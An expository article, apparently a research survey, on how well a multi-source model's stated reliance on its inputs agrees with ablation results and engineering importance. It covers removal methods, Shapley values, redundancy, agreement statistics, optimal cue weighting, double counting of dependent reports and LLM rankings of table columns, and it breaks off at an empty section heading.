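# How far stated, ablation-based and engineering measures of input reliance agree in multi-source models

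## Three ways to measure reliance on a source

A multi-source model produces one answer from several separable inputs, called sources. The sources may be an image and a text, a set of retrieved documents, the columns of a table, or the camera, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) on a car. Suppose a shopper with a nut allergy photographs the label on a jar of pesto, pastes in the product page from the shop's website and asks an AI assistant whether the pesto is safe to eat. The assistant replies that it contains cashews. The shopper can't tell from the reply whether this came from the photo, the page or both, which matters if the shop last updated the page two years ago.

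Researchers measure a model's reliance on a source in three ways. Stated reliance is what the model reports about how much the source contributed, which the shopper can get by asking. Ablation-based reliance is the change in the model's output or error when an experimenter removes, masks or replaces the source under controlled conditions. For the pesto, the experimenter would ask the question again, once without the photo and once without the page. Engineering importance is how important analysts judge a source to be before they examine the model, based on noise specifications, fault analysis or information content. If text recognition misreads one label in a hundred, while one product page in ten is out of date, the photo deserves more weight than the page, however the assistant uses it. Engineers turn such figures into inverse-variance weights, which favour the more precise sensor, or into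 fault-tree rankings, which are based on how the failure of one part leads to the failure of the whole system.

Many systems have no such analysis. Researchers then often use an advance reference, which is a substitute that they also fix beforehand. It can be, for example, evidence that human annotators have marked or a statistic that links a table column to the correct label.

The three measures can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they describe different things. Stated reliance is a claim about the model, ablation records the model's behaviour, and engineering importance is a fact about the task. If an assistant relies on the stale web page and says so, its report matches the ablation result but agrees poorly with the engineering analysis. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) make the same distinction in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, a study of models that take images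 and text together. They count a claim as faithful if it matches what the model does, even when the model does the wrong thing. No published study seems to apply all three measures, including a genuine engineering analysis, to a single system. Studies usually compare two of them, and some use a reference set in advance in place of the engineering analysis.

### Forms of stated reliance

A model's stated reliance can take the form of weights ("70 percent photo, 30 percent page"), a ranking of the sources, a document cited for each sentence of the answer, or predictions of the answers the model would give from the photo alone and from the page alone.

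The first three forms need interpretation before they can be compared with an ablation. A weight of 70 percent might refer to accuracy, the probability of the answer or influence in a looser sense, and the model's output rarely makes clear which. A ranking omits how much each source matters. A citation indicates that a document supports a sentence, but the model may have already learned the fact elsewhere. Predicted answers can be tested directly, because the experimenter can give the model the specified inputs and check whether it produces the predicted answer.

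Javadov and colleagues built their test on this. When a model had both inputs, it named the answer that each input alone would support. When it had only one, it named the answer it would give if it also had the missing input, and chose between a statement that its evidence was sufficient and a statement that it was not. The researchers asked for a named answer rather than a yes-or-no reply about needing more input because a named answer is a stronger commitment. They also avoided yes-or-no wording for the sufficiency choice, because replies to such questions can shift sharply when the wording changes but the content doesn't.

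### Formulas for ablation

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods for explaining models all work by simulating the removal of inputs. Three choices define each method: how it removes an input, which behaviour of the model it tracks, and how it condenses the results into one number per input. To write down the third choice, let D be the full set of d sources, and let u(S) be the model's score when it has only the sources in a set S. This score might be accuracy or the probability of the original answer.

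The leave-one-out test removes source i, keeps the rest and records the change:

u(D) − u(D without i)

It measures necessity. The sole-source test goes the other way: it keeps source i, removes the rest and checks whether the original answer returns, which measures sufficiency. As a number, the gain from one source over none is

u(i alone) − u(no sources)

a quantity that statisticians also estimate under the name "leave one covariate in", as *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) notes. For answers in words, a match is more natural than a difference. Javadov and colleagues collect the inputs whose solo answer equals the joint answer. With a photo and a page there are four possible results: only the photo reproduces the answer, only the page does, either does, or neither does and the model needed the two together. The same rule applies unchanged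 to the answers the model predicts and to the answers it gives, so claim and behaviour end up in the same four categories.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, sits between necessity and sufficiency. Imagine adding the sources one at a time, in every possible order, and noting each time how far the score rises when source i arrives. The average rise is its Shapley value:

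φ(i) = (1/d) × Σ (u(S with i) − u(S)) / C(d−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that lacks source i, |S| is the number of sources in that set, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size. With two sources, the formula gives the average of the leave-one-out change and the sole-source gain. Shapley values add up to the full score minus the score with no sources, so they are easy to read as shares of a total. But an exact calculation needs the score for all 2^d subsets, which means eight scores for three car sensors and more than a trillion for forty table columns. Practitioners with many sources therefore estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

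Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a measure that they call model reliance. It scrambles a source and leaves it in place, by pairing its value from one example with the other inputs and the correct answer from another example. Then

model reliance = error with the source scrambled / original error

A value of 2 means that the error doubles, and a value of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the source. Values below 1 occur when the model uses the source in the wrong direction, for example by treating a negative relationship as a positive one. The difference between the two errors can replace the ratio. Both measures rank the sources of one model in the same order, but they can rank sources differently across models. For example, a rise in error from 1 to 3 percent has a larger ratio but a smaller difference than a rise from 20 to 40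 percent.

Model reliance describes a single model, and Fisher and colleagues stress that another equally accurate model may rely on quite different inputs. They therefore also compute the lowest and highest reliance among all models in a class that predict nearly as well as a chosen benchmark. This range bears on engineering importance. If even the lowest value is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the source. If the range is wide, a mismatch between one model's ablation scores and an engineer's ranking may only mean that the model reaches similar accuracy using different inputs.

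### Choices that alter the result

The measured effect of removing a source depends on how it is removed. For example, a model might estimate room temperature by averaging two thermometers, both of which read 20 degrees. Setting the first reading to zero lowers the estimate by 10 degrees, while replacing it with a long-run average of 15 lowers the estimate by 2.5 degrees. The estimate doesn't change if the first reading is filled in from the second thermometer, or if a new model is fitted to the second thermometer alone.

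An input can be deleted outright if the model accepts a varying number of inputs, as most chat models do. Javadov and colleagues remove it from both the message and the list of inputs in the task description, so the prompt never mentions something the model can't see, except in one task with a fixed set of cameras. Models with fixed input slots need a filler, commonly zeros or grey pixels. These fillers work best if the model was trained with missing inputs and learned that a zero means "missing". A model without that training treats the zero as a real reading. Blurring an image removes even less information. Covert and colleagues point out that a large object such as a mountain stays recognisable, and they don't count blurring as full removal.

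Shuffling a source between examples keeps each value realistic but can create impossible combinations. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of a medical model that takes both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status forces the model to make predictions for pregnant men. The model is extrapolating in those cases, so we can learn little from them about how it normally uses the input. In their simulations, the outcome was based on a known linear formula with ten inputs, so the correct ranking was known. When the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling made random forests and neural networks appear to rely on them more than on three others with the same coefficient. The same test ranked the inputs correctly for a linear model. The problem therefore requires both correlated inputs and a flexible model, and most multi-source systems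 have both.

One repair is to draw replacement values that fit the sources still present. Sampling these values exactly is intractable, as *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) explains, so the standard implementations use plain shuffling instead. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that the repair can also make a source look important when the model doesn't use it. Suppose the assistant reads only the photo. If we keep the page and replace the photo with a plausible one that fits it, the assistant still answers correctly, so the page passes a sole-source test even though the assistant never read it.

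Retraining a model on the altered inputs avoids testing it on inputs unlike any it has seen, and this can change the result greatly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a large image-recognition dataset. The accuracy of a network trained on intact images fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. Networks trained from scratch on the damaged images reached 63.53 percent. Most of the first network's drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, and a much smaller part from the missing information.

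But the retrained network is a different network, as *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) objects and Hooker and colleagues concede. Fisher and colleagues call the result "algorithm reliance" because the two models share only the training procedure. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that retraining shows which inputs matter for accuracy overall, but not which ones mattered for a particular prediction. Keep-and-retrain is the sole-source counterpart, but each data point in either test requires a full training run, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that this has confined such tests to small scale. A score from a retrained model is best read as evidence about the task, which makes it closer to engineering importance than to anything the original model could state about itself.

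The last choice is whether to score how far the output moves or how much accuracy falls when a source is removed. If the model goes from one wrong answer to another, the output changes but accuracy doesn't. Removing a misleading source gives a positive output change but a negative accuracy loss, as when the assistant's answers change and improve without the stale page. Stated reliance concerns the answer the model gave, so output change is the fair comparison for it, while engineering importance concerns error and should be compared with accuracy loss. If a comparison uses the wrong score for either measure, some of the disagreement it reports will come from that mismatch. Chat models also normally pick their words partly at random, so an answer may change even when no source has been removed. Javadov and colleagues rule this out by having the model always take the most likely next word.

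### Redundant sources

Redundancy is overlap in what sources convey, so that one can replace another. In the pesto example, the label and the page both list cashews. The assistant can still find the cashews if we delete either the photo of the label or the page, so both leave-one-out scores are zero. If we delete both, it can only guess. Covert and colleagues warn that correlated inputs can each score near zero even when they matter a great deal together.

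The table gives invented figures for a model that answers yes-or-no questions. The model gets 50 percent right by guessing and 90 percent right when it has all the information it needs, which leaves a difference of 40 points to explain.

| What sources A and B hold | Leave-one-out change (A, B) | Sole-source gain (A, B) | Shapley value (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies: either one suffices | 0, 0 | 40, 40 | 20, 20 |
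| Complements: only the pair suffices | 40, 40 | 0, 0 | 20, 20 |
| A holds everything, B nothing | 40, 0 | 40, 0 | 40, 0 |

The leave-one-out test doesn't detect reliance on the copies, and the sole-source test doesn't detect reliance on the complements. The Shapley value detects both but doesn't distinguish between them, even though a system with copies still works after losing either source and a system with complements fails. An audit that reports only one of these columns therefore omits information that the system's user needs.

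Redundancy can also make stated reliance and ablation disagree. Suppose the assistant reads the photo first and turns to the page only when there is no photo. Its answer about the pesto came from the photo, so "100 percent photo" would be a correct report of that run. The leave-one-out score for the photo is still zero, because ablation measures what happens when the photo is removed, and the assistant would then get the same answer from the page.

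Information theory gives the general rule. Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the amount that knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Covert and colleagues prove that, for an ideal classifier under the usual logarithmic loss, and with replacement values that fit the remaining sources, the score u(S) equals the mutual information between the sources in S and the correct answer, plus a constant. Subtract the score without source j from the full score, and what remains is

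I(X_j ; Y | all other sources)

which is the information in source j that the other sources don't already supply. Removing a source costs that much and no more, however informative the source is by itself. For an exact copy the quantity is zero.

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, build two summary measures from these quantities. The average degree of redundancy is the sum of the information each source conveys alone, divided by the information all the sources convey together. The average degree of vulnerability is the sum of the information lost when each source is removed, divided by the same total. If three sources are all copies of the answer, redundancy is 3 and vulnerability is 0. If the answer is whether an odd number of three independent binary sources are on, no source conveys anything alone and all three are needed, so redundancy is 0 and vulnerability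 is 3. If one source holds the answer and the other two are irrelevant, both measures are 1.

The problem is worse with three or more sources when any two suffice but no single one does, as when a passcode is split so that any two of three people can restore it. Redundancy and vulnerability are both 0. The leave-one-out and sole-source tests therefore find no reliance on any source, even though the sources together determine the answer. The Shapley value gives each of the three sources a third, because it includes the step from one source to two. Otherwise the experimenter has to remove sources in pairs. Hooker and colleagues deal with redundant pixels in a similar way, by removing larger and larger fractions and looking for the point where accuracy suddenly drops.

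### Scoring agreement

Once a study has two sets of reliance scores, it needs a measure of how well they agree. Rank correlation compares the orders. Spearman's coefficient, for n sources without ties, is

1 − 6 × Σ g² / (n(n² − 1))

where g is the gap between a source's two ranks. Kendall's coefficient takes every pair of sources, subtracts the number of pairs in opposite order from the number in the same order, and divides by the total number of pairs. Both run from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones.

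Rank correlation ignores the size of the differences between weights. If a model's stated weights are 60, 30 and 10 percent and ablation gives 90, 8 and 2, both coefficients are 1, even though the stated weights badly understate the model's dependence on the first source. Rank correlation is also very coarse when there are few sources, as in many of these systems. With two sources it can only be 1 or −1, and a random ranking scores 1 half the time. With three, a random ranking scores 1 one time in six. If two redundant sources both have leave-one-out scores of zero, there is no order to compare.

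Normalised shares keep the sizes of the scores. The analyst divides each score by the sum of its set, so that both sets add up to 1, and then takes half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets. This distance is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares with no overlap. The example above gives 0.30. The distance can be small even when the order is reversed. Stated weights of 35, 33 and 32 percent against measured shares of 32, 33 and 35 percent give only 0.03, though this reversal is most likely harmless because the weights are so close. A bigger problem is that normalising discards the total, so a model that barely uses any of its inputs can have the same shares as one that collapses without them. The shares also lose their meaning when some scores are negative, and they are undefined when all the scores are zero.

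Both methods usually work on averages over a dataset. Per-item match is the proportion of individual questions on which the stated source is the one that ablation picks out, and it can be low even when the averages agree closely. Suppose a model credits the photo on 50 questions out of 100 and the page on the other 50, and ablation also finds 50 of each. The model may still be wrong on every question. Javadov and colleagues caution that their own comparison of overall distributions doesn't imply item-by-item agreement. Per-item match also needs a baseline. If the page decides 90 percent of the questions, a model that always credits the page scores 90 percent without tracking which source decided each answer. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, gives that model zero. Per-item match doesn't measure how much a source mattered, so a source that barely tipped the answer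 counts the same as one that settled it.

Each agreement score misses something that another captures, so a study that reports only one leaves out much about how well the measures agree. Noise in either measure also tends to lower agreement, though correlations have a standard correction for unreliable measures.

### The precedent in psychology

The comparison of stated with revealed weights is older than machine learning. In policy-capturing studies, psychologists had doctors, managers or other judges rate many cases that varied on several cues, used regression to recover each cue's weight in the ratings, and compared those weights with the ones the judges claimed to use. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but explained their choice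 by the quality of the stockings and did not mention position. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour from general theories of what would plausibly influence someone, and cannot directly observe what did. Similarly, a model's stated weights can agree with the ablation because they reflect a plausible guess about which source ought to matter. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (Vebman, 2023) adapts Fisher and colleagues' scrambling measure from machine learning to people, and applies it to interruptions by US Supreme Court Justices. Since nobody can rerun a Justice's choices with one variable scrambled, Vebman estimates the counterfactual choices from past behaviour. He also proposes ranking the variables behind a university admissions officer's decisions and comparing the result with the ranking from an idealised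 rule, which serves as an advance reference.

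## Noisy cues and the statistically optimal weighting

Engineering importance is easiest to define when several sensors measure the same quantity and engineers know how noisy each one is. The noise levels alone then determine the best way to combine the readings.

Suppose each sensor i reports the true value plus an error that averages zero and has variance σᵢ², and that the errors of different sensors are unrelated. A weighted average of the readings, with weights w that add up to 1, has the error variance

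Σ wᵢ²σᵢ²

At the minimum, shifting a little weight from one sensor to another can't reduce this sum. The rate at which the sum changes with each weight, 2wᵢσᵢ², must therefore be the same for every sensor, which makes each weight proportional to the inverse of the variance:

wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σⱼ²)

The combined estimate has error variance 1/Σ(1/σⱼ²), which is lower than that of the best single sensor. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (Ghosh and Butler, 2026) explains how neuroscientists use these formulas to study perception. They estimate the noise of each sense from trials that involve only that sense, predict how precise people should be when using two senses together, and compare the prediction with people's measured precision. Ernst and Banks (2002) found that adults combine vision and touch nearly optimally.

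### An ideal system with three sensors

If sensors A, B and C have error variances of 1, 4 and 4, their inverse variances are 1, 0.25 and 0.25. The optimal weights are therefore 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and the combined error variance is 0.67.

An experimenter could ablate this system by removing one sensor and recomputing the best weights for the other two. Removing A raises the error variance to 2, but removing B or C raises it only to 0.8. The experimenter could instead keep the original weights and replace the sensor's reading with the long-run mean of the quantity. If the quantity itself has a variance of 9, the error variance rises to 4.22 when the mean replaces A and to 0.81 when it replaces B or C.

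| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weight | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Share of added error, other sensors reweighted | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Share of added error, weights kept and reading replaced by the mean | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

All three rows rank the sensors identically, and a truthful report of the weights would match the top row. The sizes of the shares differ even though the system is working correctly. Removing a sensor with weight w adds error proportional to w/(1−w) when the other sensors are reweighted, and roughly proportional to w² when the weights stay fixed. Both formulas exaggerate the best sensor's lead. The distance between the shares, measured as in the previous section, is 0.17 between the first two rows and 0.26 between the first and third. A gap of this size between stated weights and ablation shares is therefore not yet evidence of misreporting. A fairer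 test is to compare the model's ablation shares with those an ideal system would produce under the same removal method.

### Language models estimating lengths and distances

In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) tested whether language models combine noisy cues in this way. They gave nine models three tasks that could be shown as text or an image: locating a marker on a line, estimating the ratio of two line lengths, and estimating the straight-line distance between the two ends of a winding path. The text version drew the lines in keyboard characters or described the path in words. Each model answered from the text alone, the image alone and both together. They turned off extended reasoning where they could, but for GPT-5 Mini they could only reduce it to the lowest setting.

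Ma and colleagues compared each model's joint answers with two versions of the optimal combination. The "non-oracle" version applies inverse-variance weights to the model's own text-only and image-only answers, using the variance of those answers and not the true values. A model that gives the same estimate for every image therefore looks perfectly reliable on images, because its answers have no variance. The "oracle" version avoids this problem by using the true values to correct each set of answers for systematic stretching or offset. It then weights the answers according to their remaining errors, including any correlation between the text errors and the image errors. The score is the error of the optimal combination divided by the error of the model, so a score above 1 means that the model did better than the combination.

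GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models but combined its cues poorly. On the path task, its error was about 1 percent of a constant guess's error when it had the text, and about 20 percent when it had the image. If the two errors were unrelated and unbiased, the optimal weight on the image would be only about 1 in 400, yet the image still affected the model's joint answers. Llama-4 Maverick did better than the references, and it was the only model that performed best with both inputs on every task. A random forest, which can capture non-linear patterns, predicted Maverick's joint answers from its single-source answers better than any linear rule did. The "optimal" weights are optimal only among weighted averages, so a model that departs from them may be combining the sources more effectively.

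In the line-ratio task, many models correctly gave the images less weight when they were blurred. Ma and colleagues also checked whether models relied more on earlier trials when the current image became blurrier or when they received more context. They scored only the direction of each change, so a model can score well and still weight its sources badly. GPT-5 Mini had the highest total, 11.9 out of a possible 15.

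These references don't strictly measure engineering importance, because the noise estimates come from the tested model's own answers. In effect, the study compared a model's behaviour when given each source alone with its behaviour when given the sources together, using the optimal formula to connect the two. It didn't ask the models how much weight they gave to each source.

### Conflicting text and images

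Many questions call for a choice between answers, which can't be averaged. For these, the counterpart of inverse-variance weighting uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. In the pesto example, the error rate is 1 in 100 for the photo and 1 in 10 for the page. If cashews are as likely as not to begin with, the photo adds ln 99, or 4.6, to the log-odds of the answer it supports, while the page adds only ln 9, or 2.2, because it is less reliable.

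For an ideal observer with independent sources, removing the photo takes away exactly the 4.6 in log-odds that the photo would contribute alone. The leave-one-out and sole-source tests therefore agree when scored in log-odds, but not when scored by accuracy. When the photo and the page conflict, the odds favour the photo by 11 to 1, so the ideal observer always follows the photo and is right 99 percent of the time with or without the page. The page's leave-one-out accuracy score is therefore zero, even though it supplies almost a third of the evidence when the two sources agree.

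Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, applied the log-odds approach to four small open-weight models. They assembled 2,765 questions in which a passage supports one answer and an image supports another, such as a text describing a grey sky with a picture of a blue one. They weakened the passages by replacing words at random and the images by blurring them, at six levels each. For every combination of levels, they measured the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's answer.

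They took the same measurement with the text alone, with the image alone and with only the question. The question-only score is the model's prior preference. Subtracting it from each single-source score leaves the evidence from the text, e_T, and from the image, e_V. Their model of the joint answer is

joint log-odds = β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V + prior

A calibrated observer has both weights equal to 1, so each source shifts the answer as much when both are present as when it appears alone. The formula assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the answer is fixed, the text gives no further information about what the image will show. If the effect of the text in the models instead depends on the strength of the image, adding an e_T × e_V term should improve the predictions.

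Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on inputs with at most one degraded source, then tested them on new questions with both sources degraded. The formula explained 80 to 86 percent of the variance in the joint scores for three models and 69 percent for Gemma 3 4B. The extra term added at most 0.1 percentage points. Following whichever source is more confident did worse by 22 to 35 points, and setting both weights to 1 by 14 to 32. The models therefore seem to blend the two sources additively, but with biased weights. This result concerns text and images, and treating sources as independent would be a mistake if one had been copied from the other.

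The biases differed between models. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave text 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight of images, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave it 1.06 to 1.45 times the weight and Gemma 3 4B was closer to even. But before any degradation, the passages supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the images, mostly because they contain the explicit answer. A model can therefore follow the text while giving it less weight than the image. This may explain much of what Deng and colleagues called "blind faith in text" in 2025.

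For Qwen3.5-4B on scanned documents, for example, the text supplied average evidence of 4.4 for one answer and the image 3.0 for the other. With both weights at 1, the text's answer would have been ahead by about 4.5 to 1. The fitted weights of 0.54 for text and 0.82 for images brought the two answers roughly level. A statement from this model that it had relied equally on both sources would be correct about their weighted contributions but wrong about the weights. An audit of stated reliance has to specify whether the question is about contributions or weights.

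All the fitted weights were below 1, so each source moved the answer less when other sources were present than when it was alone. Many weights moved closer to 1 when Barua and colleagues fitted averages instead of individual questions, so noise in the individual scores probably explains part of the shortfall. Predictions using the same weights were almost as accurate for other kinds of damage, such as blacked-out pixels and vaguer passages, which suggests that the weights are fairly stable properties of a model on a given dataset.

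But this method has two important limitations. Barua and colleagues score an answer by its average log-probability per token, which only approximates the log-odds in the theory. When the models reasoned before picking an option, and swapping the option labels didn't change their choice, that choice matched the sign of the score in 75 to 82 percent of cases. The reference also relies on each model's reading of a single source without checking whether that reading is sound. A model that is far too confident in every passage therefore still counts as calibrated if it is equally overconfident when an image is present.

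### Copies and dependent reports

Adding up evidence leads to double counting when sources share an origin. If the shop typed its ingredient list from the jar's label, both the photo and the page will repeat any misprint on the label. A verbatim copy should add nothing once we have read the original, because its wording will be the same whether the claim is true or false. Its odds ratio is therefore 1, and it contributes 0 to the log-odds.

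Many reports fall between a copy and an independent observation, because they draw on a shared source but make some errors of their own. For measurements with normally distributed errors, equal variances and a correlation of ρ between each pair, k reports are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three reports with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 1.9.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built an experiment in which the right answer for such reports is known exactly. A hidden state is either 0 or 1. Two hidden sources each form a reading of it, which may be wrong, and each source issues three reports, which may misstate its reading. Each report on its own is correct 65 percent of the time. The experimenters varied the dependence, which is the correlation in correctness between two reports from the same source. The prompt gave the models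 the prior probability, the error rates, the dependence and the origin of every report, and asked for the probability that the state was 1.

The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source should count as, and the probability they justify when both states start out equally likely. The last column gives the weight Shao and colleagues estimated from the answers of Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model.

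| Dependence | Correct weight | Justified probability | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% | 2.91 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level, and counted three fully dependent reports almost as if they were independent. Gemma 3 27B gave three fully dependent reports a weight of 5.5. GPT-6 Luna gave agreeing reports too little weight. It often repeated the prior, and at the two middle levels it gave three agreeing reports less weight than a single report deserves.

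A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this by telling models to use only the earliest report from each source. Opus and Sol followed the instruction in every case, and their answers got worse wherever the dependence was below 1. When the reports were independent, their mean squared distance from the exact probability rose by 0.044, about a third of the squared error that even a perfect observer can't avoid. The instruction improved Haiku's answers when dependence was high and made them worse when it was low. Following a weighting rule is therefore poor evidence that a model weights its sources well, because the rule may be wrong for the data.

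Dependence between reports also distorts ablation. At a dependence of 0.3, the second agreeing report adds 0.53 of an independent report and the third adds 0.18. An auditor who deletes one report at a time would record a loss of 0.18 for each, or 0.53 in total, although the three together are worth 1.70 independent reports. Deleting all the reports from one origin at once would give the correct figure.

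Opus and Sol achieved their near-perfect results with prompts that stated the error rates and the dependence. Both matched the exact probability in all 998 cases. When Shao and colleagues withheld these numbers and described the dependence only in words, at one of four levels, Opus and Sol matched the exact probability in 319 and 435 cases. Some decline was unavoidable because the models no longer had the information needed to calculate the exact answer. Both still gave agreeing reports less weight as dependence increased.

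Language models have further trouble with prompts that look more like ordinary documents. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged false claims about invented people, reported by invented news outlets. Two locally run models accepted far more of the claims when three reports repeated them than when only one did, and ignored a note that the copies shared a single source. Gemini 2.5 Pro took account of the note. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) examines the same problem in medicine, where several papers often report one clinical trial. It finds that language models can recognise that reports come from the same trial and still give them too much weight when judging a claim.

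### What the optimal weights require

Inverse-variance weights are a good reference only if engineers know the noise of each source, which is true of few deployed systems. Ma and colleagues chose synthetic tasks partly because they regard the noise in naturalistic ones as "unquantifiable". A laser rangefinder may come with an error specification, but a news article or a photograph in a chat usually doesn't. The errors must also average to zero, because the weights depend on variance and ignore constant bias. A sensor that reads two degrees too high with little variation gets a large weight.

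The sources must also describe the same thing. Ghosh and Butler point out that the standard formula assumes that the signals have a common source, and that researchers need a further model, known as causal inference, to work out whether they do. If the shopper pastes in the page for a different brand of pesto, no weighted average of the page and the photo is appropriate.

Dependence between errors is usually harder to establish than noise levels. Suppose B and C in the three-sensor example always make the same error. The best weights are then 0.8 for A and a total of 0.2 for B and C, split in any way, and removing either B or C does not make the estimate less accurate. When errors are imperfectly correlated, a weight can even be negative. If A and B are the only sensors and their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the best weights are 1.25 for A and −0.25 for B. B improves the estimate because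 it reveals part of A's error, but a negative weight is hard to read as a degree of importance.

Engineers who don't know the correlation can use conservative rules such as covariance intersection, which protects against double counting but gives a less precise estimate. With documents, it's often unclear even which items are copies. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) checked a sample of questions about long PDF files in which annotators had marked the evidence. In about one in five of the questions to which the check applied, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the marked evidence. An auditor who deleted only the marked passage in these files would leave a copy of that fact in place. Weather forecasting is one of the few fields where people routinely estimate the errors of their sources and calculate how much each observation influences the result.

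## Language models ranking the columns of a table

Tables suit comparisons of stated and measured reliance because each column is a separate source that an experimenter can delete cleanly. Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, ranked the columns of 15 tables in three ways: by asking a language model, by removing columns and by calculating a statistic from the data. This appears to be the closest published work to a full three-way comparison, although the third ranking is a reference calculated in advance rather than an engineering analysis.

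The tables have 4 to 25 columns and cover questions such as whether a patient's breast cancer will return or whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The nine models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 mini and seven open-weight models with roughly one to eight billion parameters. Each prompt gave the model a professional role, such as clinical oncologist, explained the columns and listed the rows as text with the answers hidden. The model had to return one label per row.

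### How each ranking is obtained

Li and colleagues obtained the stated ranking by asking the model to list all the columns "in order of their importance for predicting the target variable".

For the ablation ranking, they deleted one column from every row, had the model predict again without retraining it, and recorded how much accuracy or a similar measure fell. They call the result of this leave-one-out test the leave-any-out (LAO) score. The column whose removal lowers performance the most ranks first.

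The third ranking uses normalised mutual information (NMI) between each column and the correct label. Normalising puts mutual information on a scale from 0, when the two are independent, to 1, when each determines the other. A common version is

NMI = 2 × I(X;Y) / (H(X) + H(Y))

where H is entropy, a measure of the uncertainty about a variable. The calculation needs only the table, so the ranking is the same for every model.

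### Agreement between the rankings

Li and colleagues compared each pair of rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. The table below gives some of their results, with the number of columns in brackets. Iris is a dataset of flower measurements, Pima is a diabetes dataset, and MONK-1 is an artificial dataset whose labels follow a simple rule.

| Table | Model | Stated and ablation | Stated and NMI | Ablation and NMI |
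|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (14) | Gemma-4B | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Adult Income (14) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Adult Income (14) | GPT-4.1 mini | −0.02 | 0.24 | −0.62 |
| Breast cancer (9) | DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Breast cancer (9) | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Breast cancer (9) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.61 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
| Heart disease (15) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
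| Pima (8) | GPT-4.1 mini | −0.10 | 0.90 | −0.33 |
| Iris (4) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| MONK-1 (6) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

Many of these correlations could be due to chance. A correlation has to reach about 0.54 to be significant at the 5 percent level with 14 columns, and about 0.70 with nine. With four columns, even a perfect match isn't significant in a two-sided test, because one random order in twelve gives either 1 or −1. Models also often left columns out of their lists. Gemma-4B's correlation of 0.55 between its stated and ablation rankings on Adult Income isn't significant because, judging by the reported p-value, the model ranked only ten of the 14 columns.

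Across the whole study, the stated and ablation rankings can be compared for 132 combinations of model and table, and their average correlation is 0.06. By the study's own p-values, 16 of the 132 correlations are significant at the 5 percent level, and six of those are negative. Chance alone would produce six or seven significant correlations. Three of the 16 are correlations of exactly 1 or −1 from models that listed three columns, and a random order of three columns gives 1 or −1 one time in three.

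The stated rankings agreed better with the data. The average correlation was 0.22 between the stated ranking and NMI, against 0.03 between ablation and NMI. Both kinds of model show this gap, but it is wider for the two commercial models:

| Average over the tables | Stated and ablation | Stated and NMI | Ablation and NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.07 | 0.43 | −0.11 |
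| Seven open-weight models | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues conclude that language models tend to "explain like statisticians" without behaving accordingly. They sort each combination of model and table into one of four groups by accuracy and by the correlation between stated and ablation rankings, which they call faithfulness. Their examples are Gemini 2.5 Pro on Iris, which was accurate and faithful, GPT-4.1 mini on breast cancer, which was accurate but unfaithful, and GPT-4.1 mini on Iris, which was faithful but inaccurate. Most of the small open-weight models were neither accurate nor faithful.

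In the breast cancer example, GPT-4.1 mini classified 41 of the 56 test patients correctly (73 percent) when the prompt included labelled examples. Predicting "no recurrence" for every patient would have got 40 right. This is little evidence that the model made good use of the columns, and there may have been hardly any reliance for its ranking to reflect.

### Two mismatches in the comparison

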